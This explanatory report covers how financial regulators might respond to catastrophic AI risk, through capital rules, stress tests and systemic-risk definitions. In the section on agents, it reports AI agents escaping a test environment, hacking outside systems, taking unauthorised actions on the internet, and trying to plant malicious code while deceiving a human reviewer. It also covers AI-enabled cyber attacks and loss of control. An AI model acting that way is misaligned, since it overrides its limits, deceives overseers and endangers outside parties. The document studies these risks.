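# How financial and market regulators can respond to catastrophic risk from advanced AI

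## What do financial regulators do, and what is catastrophic AI risk?

Financial regulators are public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and the markets in shares and bonds. Governments created them to protect depositors, policyholders and investors, and to keep payments and credit flowing when firms fail. Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now warn that it could kill vast numbers of people or escape human control, and their companies raise money from the same banks and investors that these authorities oversee. This raises the question of whether a central bank or securities regulator should treat a danger to society at large as part of its job, and what it could do about it if it did.

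### The authorities

Prudential regulation uses rules and supervision to try to keep individual banks and insurers solvent and able to pay. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has done this work since 2013. It does not try to prevent every failure. As Farag, Harland and Nixon explain in *Bank capital and liquidity*, banks have to take risks to be useful, so some will fail, and the PRA then tries to make sure their failure doesn't cut off services the economy depends on.

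Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system as a whole working by limiting risks that firms share or pass to each other. A bank that looks sound by itself can still endanger the system, for instance if every other bank has lent against the same kind of property. Britain's macroprudential body is the Financial Policy Committee, which is also part of the Bank of England. The committee can recommend changes to banks' funding rules and in some cases order them.

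Market regulators, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversee share and bond offerings, trading and what companies tell investors. Insurance supervisors check that insurers will be able to pay claims, which may arrive many years after the customer paid the premium. The PRA also supervises insurers in Britain.

No global regulator has authority over these bodies. The closest equivalent is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose members include central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions. According to its *Organisational Structure and Governance* page, the FSB decides by consensus and is chaired by Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England. Its decisions are not legally binding on members, so it relies on what it calls "moral suasion and peer pressure". Bailey has used the same kind of influence on AI. He warned the G20 group of large economies about frontier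 AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. In November 2026 he called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test new models before and after release, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Governments may listen, but the FSB cannot order such tests.

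### How the basic tools work

A capital requirement sets the minimum amount of loss-absorbing funding, mostly shareholders' money, that a bank or insurer must have. Capital is a source of funding that the bank raised from its owners or kept from past profits, and does not have to repay. Farag and colleagues therefore call it misleading to speak of banks "holding" capital, as people often do, as though it sat in a vault. An invented bank shows why the distinction matters (figures in millions of pounds).

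| | At the start | After 5 of loans go bad | After 9 of loans go bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loans to customers | 90 | 85 | 81 |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **95** | **91** |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| **Capital (assets minus debts)** | **8** | **3** | **−1** |

If £5 million of loans go bad, the bank still owes its depositors and lenders the full £92 million. The owners take the loss, capital drops from £8 million to £3 million, and the bank keeps operating. A loss of £9 million would exceed the owners' whole stake, so the remaining assets would not cover the debts and the bank would be insolvent.

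A bank should not need capital for losses it can foresee. If it lends £1 each to 100 people and expects five of them to default, it can charge everyone slightly more than 5% interest and break even, leaving aside its other costs. Capital covers losses beyond the expected ones, which are hard to predict from past data. Regulators measure whether a bank has enough capital in two ways. A risk-weighted ratio counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones, so a business loan requires more capital than a government bond. The leverage ratio compares capital with total exposures without weighting them, and is 8% for the invented bank at the start. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* defends the leverage ratio as a guard against mistakes in the weights.

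A stress test estimates whether firms or the financial system would survive a specified severe scenario. For example, a supervisor might estimate how a fall in house prices together with a jump in unemployment would affect each bank's capital. A bank that does badly may have to strengthen its capital by a deadline, as the Bank of England's *What is capital?* explains. Other exercises explore unlikely but worrying threats, or trace how trouble would spread from one kind of firm to another. All of these exercises depend on someone thinking of the right scenario.

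Disclosure works by informing investors, who remain free to buy despite the warnings. A company that offers shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that includes risk factors, which describe what could make the investment lose value. US securities law treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

Banks also depend on technology companies that no bank supervisor licenses. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Union's macroprudential body, gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that brought down millions of Windows devices, each of which had to be repaired by hand. British law lets regulators oversee a supplier outside finance as a "critical third party" if its failure could disrupt many financial firms. Regulators can then examine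 the supplier's resilience, which no single bank can easily check. In July 2026 the Bank of England was still urging the country to put this regime into operation (*Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

Emergency lending helps a bank that has enough capital but not enough cash. Before any of its loans went bad, the invented bank was solvent, with £8 million of capital, but it had only £10 million in cash and bonds. If depositors had demanded £15 million in one afternoon, it could not have paid them, because its borrowers would not repay their mortgages for years. A central bank acting as lender of last resort lends to a solvent bank in this position so that it does not have to sell its loans quickly at a very low price. Deposit insurance, which covers up to £120,000 in Britain, makes depositors less likely to run in the first place. Central banks can also buy assets directly when a market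 stops working. A loan cannot make up for losses, however. After £9 million of bad debts, the invented bank would still be insolvent if it borrowed from the central bank, and it would have that loan to repay as well.

Trading halts are a cruder tool, triggered by a circuit breaker that stops trading in a share or other instrument once its price crosses a preset threshold. Cecchetti and colleagues cite evidence that halts reduce volatility once they begin, but also that prices swing much more as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. A halt gives people time to find out what has happened but doesn't address the cause.

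### What counts as a catastrophe

In debates about AI, catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of a society, such as mass death or the lasting failure of critical infrastructure. The 2008 financial crisis falls well short of that, although according to the Bank of England it brought Britain its deepest recession for 80 years and left a million more people without jobs. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

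AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. People could misuse it to do deliberate damage on a huge scale, for example with a biological weapon. People could lose control of AI systems, so that the systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them, who cannot reliably correct or stop them. Shared infrastructure such as power, telecoms and payments could fail because it all relied on a few AI systems or suppliers with a common flaw. Or AI could disrupt the economy so severely, for example by eliminating most paid work within a few years, that governments and other institutions could not cope.

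The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a synthesis of the scientific evidence, covers many of the same risks. It groups them into malicious use, malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and wider social effects such as those on jobs, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Discussions of extinction usually concern misuse or loss of control. Catastrophes that arise through infrastructure or the economy are closer to what central banks already study.

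How near these risks are depends partly on what AI models can do, which has changed fast. According to the Bank of England, frontier models in 2024 could complete only short, self-contained computer-security tasks. By mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had observed them carrying out multi-stage attacks on simulated company networks with little human input, work that would take skilled professionals days. One model took under 11 minutes to solve a puzzle that takes a human expert about 12 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not establish how the models would perform against a well-defended bank. The same abilities also help defenders. For example, Mozilla reported fixing 423 bugs in Firefox in a single month, about 20 times its usual rate.

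There is less evidence on loss of control. In May 2026 the research organisation METR concluded that the leading AI agents inside companies plausibly had the means to start running without permission, but could not do so robustly. Developers have since released stronger models and use AI to speed up parts of AI research, particularly coding.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Financial regulators and the EU's AI Act both use the phrase "systemic risk", and they mean different things by it.

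Systemic risk in finance is the risk that failures spread until the system stops providing payments, credit or insurance. The original shock can be quite small. A bank that collapses cannot repay the banks that lent to it. It may also sell its assets in a hurry, which pushes down the value of the same assets held by banks that never dealt with it. Cecchetti and colleagues trace the danger to five sources: funding that can be withdrawn faster than firms can turn assets into cash, exposure to the same shocks, links between firms, services with few substitutes, and heavy borrowing.

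The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and effects, so the risk need not involve a bank. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, public health, security or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A code of practice from July 2025 lists four systemic risks for developers to assess: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological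 and nuclear weapons.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the Act took the wrong lesson from finance. They argue that decades of research on financial crises looked at how parts of a system interact, whereas the Act looks at the properties of one very capable part. Suppose that hundreds of investment firms use middling models trained on much the same data, and that all the models recommend selling on the same morning. The resulting crash would be systemic in the financial sense, but it would happen because the models were similar, even though none was among the most advanced. The Act's definition also shifts as models improve, so a model can drop out of the top class when a better one appears, even if people go on using it as before.

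The Act covers harm that passes from a model down into the products built on it, but not harm that spreads between systems that merely resemble or react to one another. Hacker and colleagues accept placing the heaviest duties on the largest models, which can spare small companies and focus enforcement. They object to writing that choice into the definition, as if lesser models could not cause systemic harm. A bank supervisor would find this criticism hard to answer, but it has less force for risks such as help with weapons, where the danger grows with what a single model can do.

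### Three things a regulator might be trying to do

A regulator responding to AI risk may be trying to protect finance from AI. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (Britain's market regulator) and the Treasury told financial firms to prepare for AI-enabled cyber attacks by fixing software flaws faster, watching their suppliers and being ready to recover. The preparation succeeds if people can still pay for things the day after an attack. Cecchetti and colleagues judge that existing tools, with suitable adjustments, are probably enough to keep finance resilient as its use of AI grows. However, they were extrapolating from the state of AI in autumn 2025, and they acknowledge that later advances might require an entirely new approach.

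Protecting people who invest in AI companies is a different aim from reducing catastrophic risk. Investors need an honest account of what could destroy the value of their shares. If a developer discloses that its technology might end humanity, and investors buy at a price that reflects that risk, the disclosure has protected them without making the world any safer.

More ambitiously, a regulator could use financial rules to make AI development itself safer. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest "skin-in-the-game" requirements, which would give AI providers a stake in the outcome, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to put their own wealth in their funds. The same report acknowledges that AI providers are outside the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary around the firms and activities that a financial regulator may supervise.

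A tool that serves one of these aims can do nothing for another. If banks had to fund their loans to AI developers with more capital, they would be more likely to survive a developer's collapse. But the developer would train its models more carefully only if higher borrowing costs, or conditions attached to the loan, gave it a reason to.

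## How could advanced AI cause a catastrophe that involves the financial system?

Most of the ways AI could badly damage finance begin outside the financial system, for example with a break-in at a software company or a power cut, and reach banks through the payments they have to make every day. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described the later steps in a speech. An outage interrupts payments, so firms cannot deliver the cash or securities they owe one another. They miss margin calls, which require traders whose positions have lost value to put up more cash. Worried customers may then withdraw their money.

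Suppose a pension fund owes a clearing house £20 million by noon. It has the money, but its bank's systems are down. The clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and has to pay the other side, so it may declare the fund in default and sell the fund's holdings. The sale pushes prices down, and other funds face margin calls of their own. Nobody has made a bad loan, so the capital that protects banks against bad loans would do little to stop the problem from spreading.

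AI could make such an event more likely by aggravating existing weaknesses in finance. Cecchetti and colleagues, writing as advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU's macroprudential body, ranked eleven features of AI that could worsen the five sources of systemic risk they identify. They ranked difficulty of monitoring first, because AI systems are too complex for users or authorities to oversee well. Next came dependence on a few providers, any of which could become a single point of failure, and then the use of similar models, which leads firms to take the same positions. Firms can also trust a model too much after it does well in good times, and so take more risk and check its work less. AI's speed makes a bad process harder to stop, and information is easier to hide in such complex systems.

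In December 2025, malicious use ranked only seventh in the list of risks. Below it were false outputs, reliance on past data that contain few extreme events, unsettled legal responsibility, and the chance that users would rush to withdraw when they found a flaw they could not understand. By the following summer, in a change that began with a single model, the chair of the FSB was calling cyber attacks the most immediate concern.

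### Attacks on many firms at once

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every big operating system and web browser. According to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, Mythos dominated discussions soon afterwards at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington, where most finance ministers and central bankers had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Andrew Bailey called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already called in the heads of large Wall Street banks and the chair of the Federal Reserve.

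Some officials knew more than others about the model that worried them. Anthropic had shared it with about 40 companies, including JPMorgan Chase, so that they could start fixing their systems. Most European regulators and executives had not been able to test it, and one banker said it was too early to know how serious the threat was. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, saw no governance framework for such models. Bailey worried that rules introduced too early might miss their target or distort the technology, and that if they came too late "things can get out of control".

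The Bank of England said in its July *Financial Stability Report* that AI shortens the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders overlooked, while a bank has to check each reported flaw, work out which systems it affects, then write or obtain a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything else. By 22 May, Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that usually reports fewer than five flaws in its products each month, reported 26 in May, and AI models had found most of the underlying problems.

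Even legitimate use of these models therefore strains the financial system. Firms that install more patches, and install them faster, run a greater risk that one of them causes an outage. In the Bank of England's most favourable scenario, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but firms patch continuously and come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their security.

The Bank also considered a future in which large banks protect themselves but smaller suppliers do not. If one supplier was attacked, or shut down as a precaution, several banks would be interrupted on the same day. In the Bank's worst case, criminals and hostile states also gain access quickly. Attackers exploit the same weakness at many firms, suppliers cannot help all their customers at once, and the disruption spreads through payments, trading and the settlement of trades. People lose confidence partly because nobody can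 tell how bad the damage is.

Access matters because some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets anyone run and alter them. These "open-weight" models trail the best closed ones by perhaps four to eight months, and users can often remove their safeguards easily. Restricting a model like Mythos to trusted companies allows time for repairs, but other models will catch up.

Bailey took this argument to governments in August, in a letter to the G20. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), he asked authorities to support the safe release and deployment of models as a priority, and asked financial firms to make sure they and their main suppliers could recover from attacks. He was especially worried about "highly concentrated third-party service providers", as quoted in Infosecurity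 Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. His broader complaint, reported in Cooban's *Advanced AI threatens the world's financial system, watchdog says* (2026), was that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy frontier models. Bailey was asking for controls on AI development, over which the FSB has no power. The FSB promised only to look at steps within its mandate and expertise.

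### The December test

In July the Bank of England pointed out that the models had so far beaten only small, undefended networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then spent five months building a much harder one, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network simulated a company doing sensitive commercial research, with automated protection on its machines and a separate, locked-down workstation for administrators. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had no deliberate weak point for the models to find, unlike earlier AISI networks.

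The models had to take administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. AISI tested three OpenAI models, with the results below. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
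|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the safeguards that block such use in the public versions. The network had no security staff watching it and no human or AI responding to alarms. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting through the outer defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that some of Windows' built-in protections were off and that, unlike most real organisations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services.

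These are large allowances, and a bank with a competent security team would be a harder target. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, since better tools, more money or a human guide could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some British company networks as they are now, though he did not think the test proved that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He expected open-weight models of similar ability during 2027.

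For finance, the low cost may matter more than the success rate. Attacking many firms at once used to require many skilled people. If a thousand real networks were as vulnerable as the simulated one, which nobody has shown, attacking them all at $168 each would cost $168,000 in computing. Outside banking, an AI-powered hack left some online services of Britain's benefits department down for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An attack that stops payments at many banks at once is still hypothetical, but serious enough for the Bank of England to include frontier AI in its 2027 test of firms' operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

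### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In July 2026 two organisations disclosed cases that, unlike the attacks described so far, had no human attacker behind them. Both involved AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with little human input. OpenAI said that some of its experimental models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's system, as Cooban recounts. Days later AISI discovered that agents in one of its own security exercises had been acting against people and organisations outside the test.

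AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. The *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

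It is uncertain how much this shows about agents in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the behaviour went well beyond the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". AISI could not establish when the agent had recognised that its actions were real, and has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

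An AI agent could harm banks without violating its instructions, because no company can list everything an agent must not do. For example, thousands of firms might let the same agent manage their cash and instruct it never to miss a payment. If markets looked unstable one morning, every copy of the agent might draw its firm's entire bank credit line as a precaution. Each firm's plan would seem sensible, but together the firms would place a sudden demand for cash on their banks that no treasurer had ordered.

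The Bank of England has been studying payments by agents because of questions like these. In its July report, the Bank asks how anyone would establish who authorised a payment, who is liable if it was wrong, and where the cash would come from if many payments had to be reversed. It also cites IMF staff, who have pointed out that an AI system can give different answers to the same request, whereas a payment system has to produce one certain result, even under stress. Requiring a human to approve every step would remove much of the danger, but also much of the reason for using agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human to check every action was "unlikely to be realistic" and that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). In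 *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told a central banking conference in June that it was up to her audience to stop the next technology surprise becoming "a test of financial stability".

The summary of the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* says that recent incidents illustrate the challenges in "aligning and controlling" both individual agents and groups of them. Aligning an agent means getting it to pursue what its makers and users want. Groups are a separate difficulty. AISI had already seen a small example, in which one agent publicly offered to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The Bank connects these developments with greater cyber and operational risk, and with firms' growing dependence on the same technologies and providers.

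The misbehaviour has been observed, but the harm to finance is an extrapolation from it. A bank could be harmed even if it had never bought an AI product. AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents inside a research setting, where the strongest models run first and sometimes without the usual safeguards.

### Similar models making the same trades

Hacker and colleagues imagine a wave of selling in which similar models all recommend selling on the same morning. This could happen without malice, even if every model did exactly what its owner asked. Suppose 50 funds each hold £200 million of the same shares, and each sells a quarter of its holding when its model gives a warning. If the funds use different models and five give a warning on the same day, those funds sell £250 million of shares. If all 50 funds use the same model and it gives a warning, they sell £2.5 billion. Buyers will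 take that much only at a far lower price, which may set off the next warning, and funds that bought with borrowed money have to sell more to meet their margin calls.

Human traders also copy one another, and computer programs have traded at high speed for decades. AI might make trading more uniform, because a few companies supply the underlying models. It might also handle unprecedented situations badly, a weakness that Cecchetti and colleagues trace to training on past data. Many models could then make the same mistake at once, and their human supervisors might be slow to overrule them after years of good results.

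Firms have not yet handed AI the decisions that would make this possible on a large scale. The Bank of England found in July that trading firms were using more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, writing code, surveillance and other lower-risk work. The Bank thinks this could change if those systems start to outperform older models in tests. For now, the evidence has to come from simulations. The Bank is working on one, Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project puts agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in an artificial market to see how they behave together.

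The British parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge in April and said its tests would concentrate on herding, the tendency of traders to move together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank warned in November that agents reacting to similar information could increase both price swings and the pressure on firms to find cash. A crash of this kind could be sudden and expensive, but power stations and hospitals would still be working, and central banks have halted market panics before.

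### Power or telecoms failures that reach payments

The physical damage can also come first, as in a long power cut. A card payment needs a working terminal in the shop, a telecoms connection and the computers of at least two banks. If the connection fails, the payment fails, even if the banks are sound. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs an energy grid or a telecoms network and breaks down. They write that the failure could quickly turn into a financial crisis by paralysing digital payments and trading platforms. The breakdown might be an accident or the result of an attack.

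The losses would then spread back to the banks. A company that cannot take payments runs short of cash, and if the outage lasts, it may miss its loan repayments. The Bank of England includes this route in its scenarios and expects limited damage to bank balance sheets as long as defenders keep up with attackers. It is less confident about a scenario in which the big banks are well protected but energy or telecoms companies are not.

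This route has the least AI-specific evidence of those described here. The faulty CrowdStrike update showed how widely one supplier's mistake can spread, but it was an ordinary software error. The grid failure in the ESRB advisers' report is an illustration, and it depends on how much control network operators choose to give AI.

It is also the route that could most easily do harm on the scale of a society, mostly through effects outside finance. A region without electricity for weeks would lose water pumping, refrigeration and medical care as well as cash machines. Keeping payments running could limit the suffering by letting people buy what food there is. But a central bank's emergency tools, such as lending to a solvent bank within hours, would not restore the power.

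### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography hides the contents of an electronic payment instruction from outsiders and proves who sent it. The proof is a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. An attacker who could forge signatures could send a bank a payment order that looked exactly like a customer's own. If the bank learned that forgeries were possible, it would have to stop carrying out payment orders or risk carrying out forged ones.

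A patch removes a flaw in a program from the machines that run it, but if the flaw is in the mathematics, banks and all their suppliers have to switch every program that uses it to a different method.

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography. They said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

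Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies say that these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

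The statement does not name an algorithm, so a bank cannot tell which of its systems are exposed. Investors did not treat it as an emergency. Bitcoin owners use digital signatures to prove their right to spend it, but its price rose briefly that day and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Nobody has reported a forged payment, and it is unknown whether anyone outside the two companies and the US government could produce one. The companies warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

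The main worry now is the timetable for replacing vulnerable cryptography. In July the Bank of England advised financial firms to start planning their move to post-quantum methods, first by mapping where they use cryptography. It said the work had to fit into investment cycles lasting several years, and the threat it had in mind was a future quantum computer. Five months later, AI had found cryptographic weaknesses without a quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own moves from several years away to the first half of 2027. A large bank with decades-old systems and hundreds of suppliers would struggle to match that, and if it hurried, the changes could themselves cause an outage, as rushed patches can.

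### Where the official concern stops

In April, officials were asking what one model could do to banks' software. By November, the Bank of England was writing about the control of AI agents in terms that AI safety researchers would recognise. But the worst outcome in its July scenarios is a system-wide cyber event, in which payments, trading and settlement break down, confidence falls, and the authorities try to restore service. The remedies under discussion include rebuilding computers from scratch in an isolated environment and running a stand-in facility that provides minimal service. These remedies depend on the attack eventually stopping and on someone still being able to carry out the repair.

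Cecchetti and colleagues come closest to going further. They write that self-aware AI and complete human reliance on AI, which they treat as potential rather than existing features, could possibly lead to "a loss of human control and extreme societal dependency", and that this could amplify the risks to finance. They propose adjusting capital and liquidity rules, strengthening circuit breakers, labeling financial products that use AI, and equipping supervisors better. None of these measures would help anyone regain control of an AI system that its developers could not stop.

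A payments failure that lasted for months would be catastrophic, and officials are right to see AI making one more plausible. But none of these routes would be enough to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. For that, people would have to use AI to create something like a pandemic, which would kill people whether or not the financial system was working, or agents would have to keep operating despite determined efforts to shut them down. In the July incident, a single reviewer turned the agent down, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

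## How does this risk differ from the risks regulators usually manage?

A regulator that sets an insurer's capital requirement has to decide how bad a year the insurer should be able to survive. British and EU rules aim for insurers to survive a year so bad that it is expected only about once in 200 years. Actuaries estimate the losses in such a year from records of fires, storms, deaths and defaults. There are no records of AI catastrophes, but for some kinds a regulator can use records of similar disasters. The influenza of 1918, which killed perhaps 50 million people, is a rough guide to what a pandemic could do, even if someone used AI to make the virus.

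Regulators have no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate its probability. Waiting for more data would not help, because people can only examine the record if extinction has not happened. That record could be the same whether extinction was likely or impossible.

An insurer also counts on its customers' losses being mostly unrelated. Suppose it covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. If the fires are independent, it should expect about 100 a year and will hardly ever see more than 130. If instead there is a 1% chance that a single cause burns down every house, the average is still 100 a year, but the insurer needs enough money to rebuild 10,000 houses at once. Hurricanes are closer to this because they damage many houses together, and insurers cope by passing some of the risk to reinsurers that also cover earthquakes on the other side of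 the world. That might still work for an AI-enabled attack on one country's power grid, but it would be much harder for an attack on software that every country uses, because the reinsurer's other customers would be claiming too.

Most financial rules assume that money can make good the loss. Deposit insurance pays the customers of a failed bank, and if the fund runs short, taxpayers can top it up. After a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would still own the land, the factories and the power to tax, so they could support the bereaved and rebuild. Extinction leaves no one to pay and no one to claim. It also removes the threat of having to pay later, which normally makes firms careful. (Limited liability weakens that threat much earlier, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested.)

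A lender of last resort needs a working payment system, a currency people accept, and borrowers who will be solvent when the emergency is over. All three survived the pandemic of 2020, when central bankers working from home bought government bonds on a huge scale. A blackout lasting weeks would disable the payment system, though perhaps only until the power returned.

Financial regulators also learn from failures. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had collapsed, and trading halts after the crash of 1987. Governments raised capital requirements after the 2008 financial crisis. An AI disaster that people survived would probably lead to new safeguards too. But nobody could learn from extinction afterward, so regulators would have to rely on near misses alone, such as the July incident at AISI, and a near miss shows only some of what can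 go wrong.

Permanent loss of control over AI is harder to classify. People might survive and still trade shares, but a central bank could not rely on anyone to carry out its instructions, and a new law would not reverse the loss. The arguments about prices below apply strictly to extinction and only loosely to this case.

### Why prices reveal little about extinction

Market prices usually help supervisors spot problems. Traders who expect a bank to fail sell its shares, and the falling price alerts officials who may have missed the problem. Traders do this because they profit if they are right. They would not survive to profit from correctly predicting human extinction, so market prices are less likely to warn supervisors of that risk.

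Suppose a share and a government bond each cost £75 today and would each pay £100 in ten years. Investors then learn of a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the payment date. Neither asset would be of use to anyone in that case, so both fall in value by about 10%, to £67.50, and the share still costs the same as the bond.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that, in general, if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still has value. If *q* is the probability of extinction, and *A* and *B* are what the two assets would be worth if people were certain to survive, the price ratio is [(1 − *q*)*A*] / [(1 − *q*)*B*], and the (1 − *q*) factors cancel. Comparing the prices of AI shares and bonds therefore shows only what investors expect in futures where people survive.

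A growing fear of extinction would reduce the value of a share whose profits lie decades away more than that of a bond due next year. The difference comes from when each one pays, and interest rates reflect how investors value money at one date relative to another. If investors' fear of extinction shows up anywhere in market prices, it should be in interest rates.

### The interest-rate argument

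The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In a standard textbook model it is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γ* × *g*

where *ρ* (rho) is impatience, *δ* (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction, *γ* (gamma) is people's aversion to uneven consumption, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. A lender gives up £100 of spending now. If there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive next year, she needs about £101 back just to break even on average, so the rate goes up by about one percentage point. Growth raises the rate for another reason. People who expect to be much richer next year would rather spend now than save, so borrowers have to offer more to persuade anyone to lend.

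| | Impatience (*ρ*) | Extinction risk (*δ*) | *γ* × *g*, with *γ* = 1 | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth, some extinction risk | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |

At the start of 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned this into an argument about AI. (They count the risk of death as part of impatience, which gives the same total.) People who expected "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, generally thought it would bring either explosive growth or extinction. Both should push long-term real rates up, yet rates were low. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. So either investors were right that such AI was unlikely within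 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong and somebody could make a lot of money. Chow and colleagues put the sum at stake in US government bonds alone at $1 trillion.

There is some evidence that real interest rates are linked to growth. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. Based on that pattern, the US ten-year rate at the end of 2022 pointed to growth of about 2.6% a year over the next decade. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) added forecasts from 89 countries in a longer academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, and found that real rates rise when people expect more growth.

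They found essentially no direct evidence about extinction, so they looked at individuals instead. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond traders would notice a risk to everyone.

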